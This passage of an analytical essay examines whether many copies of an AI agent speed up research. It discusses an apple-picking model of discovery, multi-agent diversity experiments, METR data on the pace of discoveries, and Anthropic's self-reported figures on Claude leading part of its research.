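If copies of one model tend to pursue the same discovery, the number of copies is a poor measure of research effort. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), a note for METR published in April, expresses this as an equation. Every picker in Price's orchard could reach every apple, but in Cunningham and Shetty's model, people can reach the whole tree while agents can reach only the lower branches.

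Let h be the share of apples within the agents' reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, but it has nothing to do with returns to researcher numbers.) Let u be human effort and v agent effort, each scaled by how fast that kind of picker finds apples. Then

**share of apples left = h · e^(−u−v) + (1 − h) · e^(−u)**

The first term represents the low apples, which both kinds of picker remove, and the second represents the high apples, which only people remove. Increasing v has no effect on the second term.

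In an invented example, a program has 1,000 possible improvements, and an agent can find only 210 of them. In a month, a person finds 20 per cent of all the improvements that remain, and an agent finds 95 per cent of those that remain among the 210.

| Who searches for a month | Improvements found |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 200 |
| 1 agent | 200 |
| 2 people | 360 |
| 1 person and 1 agent | 360 |
| 2 agents | 209 |
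| 10 people | 893 |
| 10 agents | 210 |

In this example λ is close to zero for agents, because a second agent adds only 9 improvements and the next eight add one more between them. The first agent is as good as a second professional, which might still persuade a company to replace its staff with agents.

The value of an agent also depends on who has already worked on the program. An agent that starts after a person can find easy improvements the person missed, but if another agent came first, it has already made them. Cunningham and Shetty therefore think it makes sense to pay for agents first, because they are cheap, and to switch to people once the agents' returns have fallen to the human level.

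Cunningham and Shetty's model assumes that the stock of possible discoveries is fixed, that people and AI agents search at random among the discoveries within their reach, and that progress depends only on thinking, not on computing power for experiments. The first assumption matters most, because human discoveries can create new ones within agents' reach. If a person invents a new kind of neural network, for example, agents can then tune its settings. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this but leave it out of the basic model.

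AI researchers have drawn their evidence mostly from attempts to make AI training more efficient. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) by about 11 per cent. Many of these changes adjusted constants. In a public competition to train a similar model quickly, two changes contributed by AI saved about 1 per cent each, whereas Muon, a training method that people devised in the same competition, saved 21 per cent.

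This is good evidence that agents were finding shallow improvements in early 2026. It is weaker evidence that a second agent adds nothing, because Cunningham and Shetty cite no experiment that started a second agent where the first had stopped. Their estimate of what agents could find as of March 2026 also varies, from improvements worth about a week of professional work in one place to around a month in another.

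### A jump with each generation of models

In the standard forecasting models, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI agents solves the problems newly within its reach, and progress then returns to the human rate. The mathematician Terence Tao gives a similar account of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, with about six hundred left, and he thinks a few more may be solved the next time the models improve a lot.

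A series of jumps may look like steady acceleration because companies release models every few months and keep improving the software around them, and because AI also speeds up the people who work on the higher branches. The difference matters to a company deciding what to buy. If the model is right, a slightly more capable agent is worth much more to it than extra copies of today's agent, which add little.

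Agents could also extend their reach by improving the next generation. Cunningham and Shetty show that this process sustains itself if the apples just above the agents' current reach are dense enough. Roughly, each doubling in the length of the tasks agents can handle has to produce more than one further doubling in the next generation. An explosion is therefore still possible if λ is near zero for copies, but it would have to come from better agents because extra copies add so little.

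Trammell's ceiling on parallel work also makes extra copies useless beyond some number, but better coordination can raise that ceiling. No amount of coordination would let Cunningham and Shetty's agents reach the high branches.

### Experiments with more agents

In several experiments from 2026, researchers varied the number of AI agents, mostly on tasks much smaller than a research problem. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares groups of identical agents with groups whose members have different roles or come from different models. Adding identical agents soon stopped helping, because their answers became more alike as the group grew. Mixed groups repeated themselves less and solved more tasks, but they too became more redundant as they grew.

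Adding agents helps less when their errors are correlated. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of c, their combined judgement is about as accurate as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones and a thousand to just under 5, which is the limit however many copies are added. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise that limit to 10, which extra copies can't do.

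*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this limit from a small pilot. (Maximilien Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope together than they do alone.) The method fits a curve to the number of agents that contribute independent evidence. One fitted number determines whether the curve levels off at a fixed maximum or keeps rising slowly. This would help explain why some papers report that ten agents do better than one and others report no gain.

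Correct answers to set questions aren't discoveries, though. If a question has one right answer, agents should agree on it, and a second correct agent is useful only as a check. Research proposals are closer to discoveries. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents proposed research ideas, and the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of truly different ideas in a set, measured their variety. The paper reports that each added agent contributed some variety, but less than a fully distinct perspective would have. It attributes this to the habits that the models share from training and their tendency to agree with each other, not to the topics running out of ideas.

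The decline alone can't establish that cause. In Price's orchard, the number of different apples per picker also falls as pickers are added, even though each picker chooses independently. Giving a group of human scientists the same task would show how much of the repetition is peculiar to AI. The best evidence that organisation matters is that groups with members from different disciplines scored 8.5 out of 10 for overall quality, against 7.95 for groups with no assigned roles. But the difference is small, and another AI model gave the scores.

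None of these studies ran the experiment Trammell proposed, in which groups of increasing size would work on one open problem for a fixed time. Agreement between short answers may also be a poor predictor of agreement in long projects. Two agents that start with the same idea could get different experimental results in the first hour and be doing quite different work by the end of the week.

### The public record of discoveries

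A large effective increase in researchers should show up in the number of discoveries, whatever happens in small experiments. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes of pace in public data and finds a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms.

The yearly rates for 2026 below simply extend the part of the year that METR had data for:

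| Series | 2025 | 2026 | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL (a tool for transferring data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month | 743 in July | 2 times |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | gains averaging about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | no change in trend | none |

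AI's contribution is clearest for OpenSSL, where METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities. The Firefox reports credit AI with only 11 per cent. People may be leaving AI out of their reports, or the fear of AI-assisted attacks may have made them search harder by every method, in which case the rise partly reflects more human effort.

The extra vulnerabilities also seem to be less important on average. Of cURL's 15 AI-marked vulnerabilities, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. One database recorded 45 per cent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers had exploited. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a vulnerability, so that gap may narrow.

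In mathematics, METR prefers lists of problems drawn up in advance, since nobody can add easy ones afterwards. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from five such lists, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. METR calls this weak evidence of an acceleration. Problems on the much longer Erdős list are also being solved faster, but the dates are unreliable, and METR can't explain why the rise began in 2024.

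The optimisation record is surprising, because people announce gains from AI most often in that field. METR followed seven long-running series. AI set the latest acknowledged record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13.1 per cent faster in its 2024 release and 0.6 per cent faster in 2025, with no 2026 release yet. Only one change to the chess program Stockfish is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

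METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent far more on running AI to look for vulnerabilities.
- Vulnerabilities may be easier for language models to find.
- AI companies may be keeping their improvements to algorithms secret.
- The data may simply be better for vulnerabilities.

A third possible explanation, compatible with the first two, is that security offers more separate places to search than chess programming does. Thousands of programs contain bugs, and finding one in Firefox doesn't reduce the number left in OpenSSL, so a thousand agents can search a thousand places. Stockfish is a single program that volunteers have been improving for over a decade, and a thousand agents would all be looking for improvements to the same code. If this explanation is right, λ for the same AI system could be high in security and near zero in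 chess programming. Counting how often separate teams report the same bug would test this directly, since duplicates should be rare while many bugs remain and more common as they run out.

METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data and warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks. The evidence of a change is weaker for science as a whole. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), a June check of preprint counts, finds that the number of papers on artificial intelligence has more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other fields have sped up only a little, if at all.

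### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public data can't show how much AI has sped up research inside the companies that build it, so the evidence has to come from those companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. By Anthropic's own ratings, its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

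Yet Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. This finding is also self-reported, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it or the number of agents. Outsiders may soon be able to check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

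These figures don't give a reliable estimate of λ, because an agent renaming files counts towards the 30,000 just as one designing an experiment does, and all the agents share the same chips. If Anthropic had 3,000 researchers (an invented number) and each agent counted as one more, research effort would have risen elevenfold, and a less than twofold gain in pace would put λ below 0.29. That low value could mean that agents duplicate each other's work, that they wait for computing power, or that most of them are much less useful than a researcher.

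People may also be slowing them down. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code is now the bottleneck at the company. This could explain why the overall pace is slow even though staff said in the survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that gain applies to half of the work and the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast.

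METR is also sceptical of such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's claims about models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It objects that Anthropic's argument does not account for the chance that research accelerates substantially before AI can do all of it. A company that checks only for full automation, or only for a doubling, could miss a smaller speed-up that is still growing.

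### Sharing results and thinking differently

Someone who expects large gains from AI researchers can reply that duplication is easier to fix among agents than among people. Ragavan and Ananth worked on the same theorem because neither had told the other about the work. Copies of an AI agent inside one company have no careers to protect, and they can read each other's notes within seconds. The company can also give its agents different instructions or mix several models, and the experiments on diversity suggest this helps.

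Anthropic has described a possible future in which people still set the direction of research but a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This scenario does not come from a test, and it could come true only if the AI agents doing the extra work found different things to do.

Better records don't automatically help agents, though. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built an AI scientist called Albert, which divides its work among agents for exploring, theorising, directing, running experiments and keeping notes. Its developers tested four designs on a simulated search for new alloys, from a simple version to one that could write its own optimisation code and consult a long-term memory of strategies. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that the added features gave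 "almost no automatic benefit". The test didn't vary the number of agents, so it provides little evidence about memory in a large group, where avoiding repetition matters more.

Sharing can even make duplication worse, because agents that read the same promising result may all follow it up, as physicists and chemists do with a fashionable problem. The agents that proposed research ideas came up with less varied ones partly because they deferred to one another. A company would have to choose carefully what its agents share, since telling them what others have finished prevents repetition but telling them what others find promising may encourage it.

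### More output without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor think science already produces more papers than it can absorb, so thirty thousand well-coordinated agents would not reassure them. They expect AI to widen the gap between output and progress. AI may make individual scientists more creative but scientists as a group less creative, because people who consult the same model get similar suggestions. The cryptography case is an example of how this could happen.

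They also expect more mistakes. Even before chatbots, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI, none produced a tool that doctors could use. Researchers who build on a wrong result waste their time, so extra output can even reduce progress.

Even accurate results can mislead a field. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict their positions well, and corrected each discrepancy by adding another small circle to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will make such patching so easy that scientists keep bad theories for longer. A thousand agents working on an Earth-centred model would have measurably improved its predictions every year without ever replacing it with a Sun-centred one.

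The argument is weakest where a computer can check the work. Both groups of cryptographers released versions of their main proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each logical step, so readers don't have to trust the AI that found them. A bug in OpenSSL is also easy to confirm once someone has shown how to trigger it. But verifying a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, and mathematicians who want to keep up with combinatorics now have about twice as many papers to choose from each month as they did in January.
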